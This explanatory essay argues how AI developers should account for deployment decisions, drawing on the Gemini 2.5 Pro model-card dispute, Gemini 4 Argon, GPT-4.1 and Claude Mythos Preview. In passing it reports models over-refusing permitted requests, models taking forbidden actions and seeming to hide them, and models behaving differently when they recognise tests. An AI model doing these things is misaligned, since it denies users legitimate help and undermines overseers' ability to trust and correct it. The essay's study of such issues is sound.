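# How AI developers should respond to outside criticism of their deployment decisions

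## Deployment decisions, their critics and what each side cannot see

A deployment decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to release a model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Choices to delay, change or withdraw a model, or to use it inside the company, are also deployment decisions. Users, researchers, journalists, legislators, campaign groups and former employees regularly dispute these decisions in public. These outside critics have no authority over the decision and have to judge it on less evidence than the developer had. The developer's evidence is incomplete too, which makes it hard to say how the company should respond to them.

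### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claimed a clear lead on common benchmarks, and published no system card with it. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls it a model card, and in practice the two terms are interchangeable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, uses "model card" in its introduction.

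Journalists soon asked where the card was. A Google spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", a limited rollout to collect feedback, and that the card would come with the production launch. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, as TIME later pointed out.

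The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It had a brief safety section, no mention of outside testers and no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. On 28 April, Google added such results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians (the page now lists 63). PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It sought to hold Google to account by making the company explain itself to people who could question the explanation and attach consequences to it. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline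 for future safety reports, and to state, for every release, which government agencies and independent testers had examined the model and when.

Google said it was keeping its promises. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company gave TIME more detail. It named three private testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said that AISI had received the model only after 25 March. The shorter statement was consistent with this timing, but few readers would have guessed it.

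The lawmakers' case rested on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google and fifteen other organisations made in May 2024. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets no deadline for publishing test results. It obliges signatories to assess risks before deployment, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google therefore had room to argue about timing, but much less about paragraph VIII, under which signatories explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Nolan and Kahn had put that question to Google in April, and the company answered it in August. The campaign itself drew roughly this distinction when PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accused Google of breaking the spirit of the first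 commitment and the letter of paragraph VIII.

The letter complained that nobody outside Google had been able to tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but did not claim that it was.

### What Google decided, and who decided it

Releasing a model involves several choices. The fullest public account of those behind Gemini 2.5 Pro is the 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google chose which tests to run: automated checks during training, attempts by specialist teams to provoke bad behaviour, and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the team that built the model. It also chose safeguards, including filtering the training data, training the model on human feedback and filtering its output in the finished product. Google also decided when to release the model and to whom, first labelling it "experimental" and then, from April, "preview".

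Google's safety framework, a published set of rules on which risks require which safeguards before development or release continues, covered the most serious risks. It defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. On one set of hacking challenges, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google judged that the model had reached no critical level. It had reached a lower alert threshold for cyber capability, so Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

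Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evidence and made the release decisions. Outsiders could supply some of that evidence but had no seat on the council.

Access can be much more finely graded than it was in 2025. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it gave the model first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes the company's plan to let those defenders and its own staff use Argon without cyber guardrails while it worked on safeguards for everyone else. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that paying customers were to get access next and the wider public later, and that Google's engineers were already using the model for daily work. Google was therefore making several deployment decisions about a single model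 at once, with different protections in each. The lawmakers' proposed definition, under which a model is deployed when the public can use it, would have missed the earliest of these decisions.

### Why the evidence is incomplete even inside the company

Google's own documents describe internal evidence that falls well short of settling whether a release is safe.

In the May 2025 card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. Google tested for these levels at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. It set each alert threshold well below the corresponding critical level, and assumed that if a model stayed under the alert threshold, no model built before the next round of tests would reach the critical level. This inference holds only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to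 the next. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, the model passed the alert threshold for cyber capability but did not reach the critical level, so the safety margin was large enough, though the model had used up part of it.

The tested model and the released model may also differ. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers also worked on an earlier version. Google then compared the general capabilities of the earlier and final versions, found no material change, and ran limited extra tests on the final one. This is reasonable when a model keeps changing until shortly before launch, but it means that part of the evidence for release came from a slightly different model.

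The weakest step is probably the inference from test scores to harm in the world. Google calls its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and it attempts no numerical estimate for the risks of automated AI research. A correct answer about a laboratory technique does not show that a novice could carry it out. To address that question more directly, Google considered a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had help from language models with novices who had only the internet. The results were preliminary, and the Gemini model in the trial, 2.5 Pro, was a generation old by then.

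Sometimes a company does not know whether its model has crossed the company's own risk threshold. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and concluded that it had not only after further analysis. In such cases, Google's rule is to treat the model as if it might have reached that level and to add safeguards accordingly.

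Developers also test mostly for risks that somebody has already thought of. Google told the OECD, an intergovernmental body that collects reports on developers' safety practices, that its evaluations "primarily focus on known risks". Test results are also less certain for newer models, which can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi reviewed Google's safety report on that model and found that its awareness of being tested had risen considerably, with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

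### The context gap

The context gap is the difference between what a developer knows about a decision and what its critic can know. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, faced this gap when he read the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card in April 2025. He called the card "meager" and, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, considered two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding results until the full launch. The first would be a serious failure of care and the second a failure of openness, but Bankston could not tell which it was. The May card suggests that Google may have drawn part of its confidence from tests of the previous model, a possibility Bankston did not raise.

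Critics also rarely learn what alternatives the developer considered. Google wrote in the April card that its council had made the release decisions, but did not say whether the council had discussed waiting three weeks for the card or starting with a smaller group of users. Developers withhold most security details too, often for good reason. The 2024 commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Google keeps the prompts for its assurance evaluations even from the team that builds the model, because the team could otherwise train the model to do well on them.

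Such reasons explain part of the gap, but they do not obviously explain why Google was silent for four months about whether and when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google eventually answered the question for a magazine in about a sentence, and it is hard to see what confidential information the delay had protected.

Critics also know things that the developer does not, most obviously what happens to users. Doshi defended the experimental label by saying that such rollouts let Google gather feedback and improve the model, which implies that the company could not learn everything it needed from its own tests. People who use a model for their work or their health find faults that no test team looked for.

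Developers can also lack specialist knowledge. As of May 2025, Google ran no open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks in-house and relied on outside testers for chemistry. For Gemini 3 Pro, it estimated the cost of each stage of past cyberattacks by asking one or two specialists per attack. A software company can't be expected to employ experts on everything, so a chemist or a hospital security officer who objects to a release may know more about the issue than anyone who approved it.

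Developers also have blind spots about themselves, and Google's use of the word "experimental" showed one. Within Google, it marked a stage on the way to a finished product, but everyone else considered a model released if anyone could open it in a browser. The lawmakers could see this without confidential information because they were outside the company, and on this point their view was better than Google's.

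Finally, the developer has money at stake in the answer. Google wrote at the time that it wanted its most intelligent model in more people's hands "asap", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on AI companies to be first had grown while safety standards fell. A commercial interest does not make the company's judgement wrong, but the company does profit from one of the two possible verdicts on its own conduct. Critics have interests of their own. PauseAI wants governments to regulate AI and said it was holding Google to account partly to help such laws pass. Its UK director told TIME that it had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby in London. Other developers had done no better. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

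An outside assessment, in which an independent body examines a model or a developer's practices in a structured way, can show developers and their critics some of what each cannot see. Assessors see things that the public cannot, and they bring methods that the developer did not choose. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI and Apollo Research for checks of this kind, whereas the open letter's criticism was based on public information. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google reports that the outside groups designed their own tests and that their findings confirmed its approach. That confirmation is Google's own reading of the findings, and its report does not name the groups that worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

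### Too risky, or too restricted

The parliamentarians thought Google had released a model too readily. Developers also face the opposite criticism, that they hold models back too long or make them less useful with needless refusals. Google acknowledged the refusals in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which listed over-refusal among the model's main safety limitations. The model sometimes declined requests that broke no policy, and could sound "preachy" when it did.

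Restricting access to a model can do more than irritate the people left out. Google says that Argon found a flaw exposing sensitive personal data in a healthcare software package used by hospitals worldwide, and that other leading models had missed it. If so, a hospital outside the circle of trusted defenders can fairly ask why it must wait. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* noted at the announcement that Google would not say when the wait would end. Critics more worried about misuse might make the opposite objection and ask why anyone should have the model with its cyber guardrails off.

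Criticism of a harmful release will probably reach a company with more force than criticism of a harmful restriction. A harmful release tends to cause an incident with a date and a victim, whereas people harmed by a flaw that a restriction left unpatched may never connect it with a model they could not use. This is a reason to take more trouble over complaints about restrictions, but not to judge them by a different standard. Google would have the same duties to the hospital and the worried critic, and would need much the same facts to answer either: what Argon could do with the guardrails on and off, and how the company chose who got it first.

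## Why a developer owes the public an answer

The parliamentarians' letter to Demis Hassabis had no legal force, and Google could have ignored it. Showing that this would have been wrong requires explaining what accountability is and arguing that a private company can owe it to people who have no authority over the company.

### What accountability consists of

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is whoever the actor must explain that conduct to, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist.

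The actor first tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, tries to justify it. The forum can then ask whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. It then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor's obligation to explain may be legal, but Bovens also counts informal and self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and they may come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing at a public agency but usually leaves it to parliament to pressure the minister. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

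Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but his definition can fit any organisation. The table applies it to a company that answers critics on its own blog.

| Part of the relationship | A post on the company's own blog |
|---|---|
| An actor | Present: the company speaks in its own name |
| A forum | Mostly missing: the post addresses everyone and nobody in particular |
| A duty to explain | Present only if the company has accepted one or the law imposes one |
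| An explanation of conduct | Usually present, but the company picks which conduct to explain |
| Questions | Missing, unless the company invites questions and answers them |
| Judgement | Partly present: readers can judge, on evidence that the company selected |
| Consequences | Possible but informal, such as bad press, lost customers or pressure for new laws |

A truthful and detailed post can still have all these gaps, which is why Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not accountability itself. Google's dealings with the press over Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to accountability, because reporters asked about the role of the UK AI Security Institute, which Google had not volunteered, and eventually got an answer. A company can also come closer on its own blog by addressing the questions of named critics and responding to their follow-ups.

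Outsiders also struggle to work out who in a large organisation decided what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. They can treat the organisation as a single actor or go to the person at the top, as the lawmakers did when they wrote to Hassabis. Either way, they do not need to find out who sat on the council that approved the release.

Bovens argues that accountability lets voters control the people who govern on their behalf, guards against abuse of power, and makes public bodies learn from their mistakes. The first reason doesn't apply to AI developers, because voters don't elect them. The others apply fairly well. A company that decides alone which risks the public will run has considerable power, and it has a motive to find its errors first if it expects questions about them. But these benefits to society don't yet show that a developer has a duty to anyone.

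### The argument from unchosen risk

The case for such a duty has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Releasing a capable model can expose people to a risk of serious harm.
2. Many of those people did not choose the risk and cannot avoid it.
3. Anyone who knowingly imposes a serious risk on others without their consent owes them a justification.
4. A justification that stays inside the company does not meet this duty, because the people at risk cannot examine it.
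5. The developer therefore owes those people its reasons, in a form that they, or someone acting for them, can examine.

Developers accept the first premise, at least for their most capable models, or they would not need safety frameworks. The premise is false for many ordinary releases, such as a small model that tidies up punctuation, so the argument creates no duty to answer to the public for those.

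*Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, by the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), helps explain the second premise. People who distrust their tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, but nobody can opt out of a public harm. Similarly, a person who refuses to use a chatbot still has to live among criminals who use one.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, but it seems right where a risk is serious and no public rule has settled how much of it is acceptable. People impose risks on strangers all the time without justifying themselves, as drivers do to pedestrians. But drivers can point to public rules on licences, speed and insurance, and most pedestrians also benefit from a society in which people drive. The rules for releasing an AI model are much less extensive, and the people who gain from a release may not be the people at risk. If legislatures set rules on how much risk is acceptable,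 developers will be able to answer more of their critics by showing that they complied.

Consent is normally a large part of what justifies exposing someone to a risk. O'Neill argues that informed consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person who gave it. A developer cannot obtain consent from everyone a release might affect. Giving reasons is a weaker substitute because it does not make the risk voluntary, but it lets people see whether the developer considered their interests. They can then object, take precautions or lobby for a law.

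A company may reason well in private about whether to deploy a system, but people outside it have little reason to believe that it did, because the company stands to make money and they cannot see the evidence.

A developer owes the public an answer even if no harm has occurred. The lawmakers did not have to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous before asking Google who had tested it.

### A user, a bystander and a competitor

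Choosing to use a model weakens a user's claim to a justification from its developer, but less so if the user had nothing to base the choice on. O'Neill says that consent should rest on information whose accuracy people can check. Someone who opened Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no system card to read. The developer owed that person an honest account of known risks before use. Some users have little choice, such as staff whose employer builds a model into software they must use, and their claim is stronger.

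The claim to an answer is strongest for people who never use the model. Suppose that criminals use one to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital cancels an operation on a woman who has never used a chatbot. She agreed to no terms of service and could not have opted out. The criminals are to blame, but the developer chose how hard its model would be to misuse, and its safeguards show that it foresaw the problem. Nobody could have identified her as someone at risk before the attack, so the developer can answer to people like her only by giving its reasons to the public, or to someone competent to examine them on their behalf.

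A developer owes its competitors no special justification for launching a better product, even though they did not choose the release and may lose a great deal of money because of it. Firms that sell in a market accept this risk and impose it on each other. If the new model could help people attack a competitor's systems, the developer owes that competitor the same explanation of the risk and the safeguards that it owes any other potential victim. The explanation need not cover training methods or launch plans.

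### A fair process when people disagree

These arguments show that the developer owes people reasons, but not which reasons are good enough. People disagree about how much risk a useful model justifies, and more testing will not always settle the disagreement, because some of it is about values. Health services face the same difficulty when they decide which treatments to pay for. The ethicist Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way to handle it, called accountability for reasonableness. They developed it for managed care in the United States, where health plans limit which treatments they cover. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the approach starts from the idea that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on the principles behind a decision.

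Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions. Decision-makers must make their reasons public. Those reasons must be ones that the people concerned can agree are relevant. Decisions must be open to revision when new evidence or arguments appear. And something must enforce the other conditions. They report that health systems in several countries explicitly apply the framework, and that it influenced NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund.

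Publicity means that a developer publishes its reasons for releasing a model as well as the test results. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores, but not the council's reasons for releasing the model before the card was ready.

The relevance condition depends on what *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, calls "fair-minded" people, who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. They could accept test results, the strength of the safeguards, the model's possible benefits and the availability of similar models elsewhere as relevant to a release, even if they weighed them differently. They would not accept a wish to launch before a rival, because it does not benefit the people who bear the risk. Google's wish to get its best model to more people quickly is a borderline case. Speed is relevant if people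 gain from having the model sooner, but then Google should say who gains and roughly how much.

This condition is harder for a developer to meet than for a health service. A health service shares a limited budget among the people it serves, so the money it saves by refusing one treatment can pay for another patient's care. An AI release may benefit users and shareholders while putting other people at risk. The developer therefore has to give reasons that would matter even to someone who gains nothing from the model.

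To satisfy the condition on revision, a developer needs a place to send objections, someone with the power to reopen the decision, and a deadline for replying. Google took four months to answer reporters about government testing, which is too long when a model may be obsolete within a year. If a model will be downloadable, critics need a chance to object before its release, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

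Enforcement is probably the weakest of the four conditions in AI. The Ugandan study allows for either voluntary or public regulation of the process. Google's safety council could provide voluntary regulation, but it also makes the release decisions, so it would be checking its own work. Outside assessors can do better, and some laws now require developers to publish certain safety documents.

A company could meet all four conditions and still release a dangerous model. Daniels and Sabin accept that a fair process is not sufficient, and say that general requirements of justice, such as a ban on discrimination, limit what the process may decide. A developer also should not assume that a fair process will make its decisions popular. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for testing the framework on the local bodies that bought health care in England, describes Daniels and Sabin's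 claims as normative. The four conditions are a standard for treating people fairly, and it would take evidence to show whether meeting them also wins people over.

The framework does fill a gap in the argument from unchosen risk. That argument concerns people a company puts in danger, and it fits awkwardly with the case of the hospital that has to wait for Gemini 4 Argon. Rationing means deciding who goes without, so a developer that restricts a model can use the same four conditions to explain its decision to those it leaves out.

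### Should a company answer only to the law and its shareholders?

On one common view, managers work for a company's owners, must obey the law, and have no further duty to explain themselves. Elected legislatures decide which risks the public should bear, so on this view a developer that answers to campaigners gives influence to people nobody elected.

Bovens points out that courts and professional associations hold people to account without having delegated power to them. This view overlooks such cases when it assumes that only those who delegated power can call anyone to account. Ownership gives shareholders a claim on managers, but it does not cancel the claims of people the managers put at risk.

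Shareholders are also unlikely to examine a particular release. Staszewski, in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that elections do not hold public officials to account for their specific policy decisions. He is writing about government, but the same is true of companies. Shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent, vote on directors and a few general proposals, and most of them invested in a business that makes its money mainly from advertising. They have no practical way to judge the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

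The history of accountability for reasonableness also counts against the objection. The subtitle of Daniels and Sabin's original article, *Limits to Health Care* (1997), includes the phrase "the Legitimacy Problem for Insurers". American health insurers had contracts, regulators and in many cases shareholders, but patients could still ask what entitled insurers to limit their care. Many companies already account for more than profit, and RSA (2021) describes business leaders who also report on their companies' effects on people and the planet. This is weak evidence of a duty, but it shows that managers can explain themselves to people other than owners without neglecting the owners.

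The argument is simpler for Google because it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Even someone who thinks companies answer only to owners and courts can think a company should keep its public promises.

The objection is right about who has the final say. If a legislature has decided how much of some risk is acceptable, a campaign group cannot overrule it by writing to the company.

### Does openness help criminals and rivals?

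A detailed explanation could show a criminal which attacks a model can carry out, or show a rival how the developer trains and tests its models. O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception helps with this problem. Doctors keep patients' records confidential without deceiving anybody, and in her view it is deception that destroys trust.

A developer can follow the same rule. It can say what it decided, what kind of evidence it relied on and who checked that evidence, while withholding the prompts and methods. It can also say that it has withheld something, and why. Google's published scores on hacking challenges give little help to a hacker. The date on which AISI received the model would give little help either, but Google left it out of its shorter statement in August 2025. O'Neill warns that people who must speak in public may fall back on evasive statements of this kind.

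Daniels and Sabin are stricter than O'Neill and want decision-makers to be "fully transparent" about their reasons. That works for most decisions about medical treatments, because explaining them reveals little that a criminal could use. AI developers need an exception for dangerous details. A company could abuse that exception if it alone decided what was too dangerous to publish, so somebody independent should see what it withholds. Commercial secrets deserve protection too, but safety techniques deserve less of it, since the public gains if rivals copy them.

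### Does publicity produce defensive paperwork?

O'Neill also raises a more awkward objection, that demands for accountability can make organisations worse at their jobs. In her 2002 lectures she described British schools, hospitals and police forces working under targets, audits and league tables. Schools had reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers, and hospitals to favour the procedures that shortened the waiting list fastest, even if other patients had greater medical need. The police had to follow such demanding procedures for preparing cases that they prepared fewer of them. Professionals spent time collecting evidence to defend themselves against possible complaints.

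An AI company could do the same by choosing tests that its model will pass, filling a system card with scores that outsiders can't interpret, and having its lawyers take out any admission of doubt.

O'Neill points out that reported trust fell while accountability grew, but this does not show that one caused the other, and she doubts that opinion polls measure trust well. Her examples of bad incentives are more persuasive because they show how the damage happens.

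O'Neill still wants institutions to explain themselves. She argues for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some freedom to run their own affairs and report to independent people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), she argues that any system of accountability should give people an incentive to behave in a trustworthy way and help outsiders decide whom to trust. Medical consent forms protect the doctor from legal liability, but they often fail to help patients decide whom to trust, because many patients cannot understand what they are signing.

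By that standard, one sentence giving the date AISI received a model may be worth more than forty pages of scores, because any reader can understand it and AISI can contradict it if it is false. O'Neill's objection is therefore a good reason to keep public answers short, specific and easy to check, rather than to give none.

### What critics owe in return

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the question of critics' own duties in an online exchange about whether Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had made a commitment that some people believed it had. Another participant argued that a company whose technology might wipe out humanity must meet a much higher standard than normal discourse requires. On this view, Anthropic had to make firm commitments, keep them, and show humanity why its decisions were justified.

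Ngo doubted that the higher standard should bind Anthropic alone. He argued that demanding a justification for everything a company does will slow it down, and that Anthropic presumably believes its own inaction could also lead to human extinction, so it could tell its critics that anyone who tries to stop it must meet a higher standard too. Ngo thought the critics had not done so, and complained that somebody had taken a line from a blog post out of context and written a critical song about it. He also objected to critics claiming to speak for humanity. Hardly anyone was asking for an explanation of this particular policy, he said, and the largest interested group was probably Anthropic's customers, who mostly wanted more models. He said he had no strong overall view.

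Ngo's first point is partly right. A critic who gets a useful model delayed can harm people, including patients at a hospital that would have used it to fix its software. But it is reasonable to expect more explanation from whoever has more control and knowledge, and that is usually the company, which makes the decision and holds most of the evidence. For the same reason, a legislator who could block a release owes more care than a user complaining on social media.

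His point about humanity is a fair warning against grand language, but developers still owe the public an answer. A patient is owed an explanation of an operation's risks even if she never asks for one. People whom a release puts at risk are likewise owed the developer's reasons, even if most of them have never heard of the disputed policy.

Critics do owe the company accuracy. They should quote it in context, say which decision they object to and what would satisfy them, and separate what they know from what they suspect. They should also disclose their own interests and publicly acknowledge a good answer from the company. Ngo argued that each side in such disputes harms the other in many small ways until both stop talking, and that specific criticism is less likely to end that way. The PauseAI UK letter did reasonably well by these standards because it made definite requests, although its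 talk of a breach of trust was unlikely to make Google more forthcoming.

A company may lose patience with a critic who behaves badly, but it still owes the people at risk an explanation. For example, if a critic writes an unfair song about a blog post, Anthropic still has to explain the policy to everyone else.

### Reasons without obedience

A company that publishes its reasons but never reconsiders them is only making announcements. The duty to give reasons therefore comes with a duty to consider objections and to change the decision if an objection is good enough, but not with a duty to do what critics want.

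Critics may be wrong because they see less of the evidence. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson describe how citizens who are rational but poorly informed will sometimes reward a president for bad actions and not for good ones. In such cases, holding the president to account makes things worse. A developer that always obeyed its critics would have the same problem. It might hold back a model that its own tests had shown to be safe, or give in to impatient users and release one whose dangers only those tests had revealed.

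Critics also want incompatible things. Different forums judge the same conduct by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Google cannot satisfy both the hospital that wants Argon now and the critic who thinks nobody should have it without cyber guardrails, but it can give each an honest explanation. An assessor who has seen the internal evidence may have a stronger claim to have the company act on the assessor's judgement instead of its own.

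In April 2025, Google could have told reporters that AISI had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, explained why it had gone ahead, and considered any objections. If it still thought the release was justified, it could have left the model online.

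## What to publish when a model is released

A good answer to criticism of a release starts with a release record, a dated account of the decision and the reasons for it, which the developer finishes before the decision takes effect. Once critics have attacked a release, everyone involved knows more than they did when it was released, and the developer can present a lucky guess as a considered judgement, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Outsiders can tell that account from an honest one only if the developer wrote down its reasons beforehand.

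Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosures give outsiders something to check later claims against.

A developer can prove that a record existed on a certain day without publishing all of it. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Many of the flaws still had no fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company published a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to reveal the specifics once a fix was in place. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Changing even one comma produces a different string, and nobody can in practice recover the text from the string.

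A developer could publish a hash of its internal decision memo on release day and show the memo to an assessor or the public later. A matching hash would prove that the memo is unchanged, though not that it is true or complete. The developer should publish only one hash for each decision, because otherwise it could hash several memos and later reveal the most flattering one.

### What belongs in the record

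The record should state which version of the model is being released, to whom, from what date and with what safeguards. It should also state who approved the release, though a job title is enough. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), requires the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve each Risk Report, a regular assessment of the danger from all the company's main models. The board and an oversight trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

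Developers should publish the evidence against release as well as the evidence for it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview called the model the company's best-behaved yet on almost every measure. That statement alone would have misled readers, but the card also reported rare cases of Anthropic's models taking clearly forbidden actions and, more rarely, seeming to hide them.

Developers tend not to publish the alternatives they rejected. Anthropic explained that it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It added in a footnote that its own policy had not required this restriction, which helps critics because they then know they are disputing a judgement, not the application of a rule. For a fuller record, Anthropic would also say whether it considered fewer partners,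 or a wider release with filters on cyber requests, and if so, why it decided against them.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, but said it was less confident in this judgment than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff. Admissions like these give critics something to quote, but they also protect the company from later accusations that it hid its doubts.

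For outside testing, the record should list who the testers were, which version they had, how long they had it, and what they did not examine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that its review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not apply to Mythos Preview. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and without that note readers could have assumed it covered the newer model too. Anthropic's summary of outside testing in the Mythos Preview card lists four areas of risk but does not name the testers, so a reader of that passage would not know whom to ask.

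Finally, the record should include the conditions under which the developer would reverse the decision. A useful condition names an observation, a response and a deadline, such as suspending access within two days if testers find a reliable way around the cyber filters. A promise to "continue monitoring" is not enough, because no finding could break it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a longer analysis of whether Mythos Preview might act harmfully on its own, has a section on observations that could change the assessment. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such behaviour low instead of very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Readers can see this change because Anthropic had published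 the earlier rating.

### Results with and without safeguards

A test result means little unless the reader knows whether the safeguards were on. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report results both with and without them. A pre-mitigation model refuses nothing, so testing it shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past every protection. A post-mitigation model is the version people use, with refusal training and filters in place. Bowen and colleagues describe four possible combinations of the two results.

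| | Safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model lacks dangerous capabilities | Probably safe to release, even as a download | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Unprotected model has dangerous capabilities | May be safe on the developer's own servers, but not as a download | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

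A developer should publish test results for the model both with and without its safeguards. If it reports only that the model refuses dangerous requests, critics can't judge how much harm a successful attack on the safeguards could do. Even if it also reports that the unprotected model is dangerous, they need the results with safeguards to judge whether the safeguards work.

Test results are inexact both with and without safeguards. Testers may miss some of what the unprotected model can do, and attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards, so good results with safeguards in place show only the minimum harm an attacker could do.

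When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers in early 2025, few published results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic mainly on versions of Claude that refused less than usual, without saying how much less. Meta published one sentence on biological and similar weapons for Llama 3.1 and did not say which version it had tested. Anthropic, at least, has since become more specific. It stated in the Mythos Preview card that its results came from the final model with safeguards unless it said otherwise, and that it had used a version without safeguards in some tests for catastrophic risks.

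### Before, with or after the release

Publishing before release lets critics find mistakes while the developer can still correct them. This matters most for downloadable models. But publishing early can reveal a new capability to attackers before defenders are ready, and the model may change before launch.

For most models, publishing the developer's reasons and evidence on release day is a sensible minimum. The developer has already decided to release the model, so it should have these ready. If some tests are still running, it can publish the decision and the evidence it relied on, list the missing results, and give a date for them. Publishing everything later is hard to defend except in an emergency, such as an urgent change to fix a dangerous fault. No emergency justified Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

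OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 was a clearer failure, because the company did not plan to publish a system card at all. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model", meaning roughly that it was not among the most capable models available.

A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a better explanation. He said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model. This is a fair argument for publishing a shorter report, but not for publishing none, because a less capable model can still have weaker safeguards. OpenAI also published the system card for o3 two days after it released GPT-4.1, so readers could not have checked the comparison on launch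 day.

"Frontier" was OpenAI's own category, and the company didn't show the evidence behind how it applied that category to GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism by publishing a page that stated which earlier assessment covered GPT-4.1, how the new model differed, and which tests it had repeated. A developer that thinks a release is too minor for a full report should publish a page like this.

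### Models used inside the company

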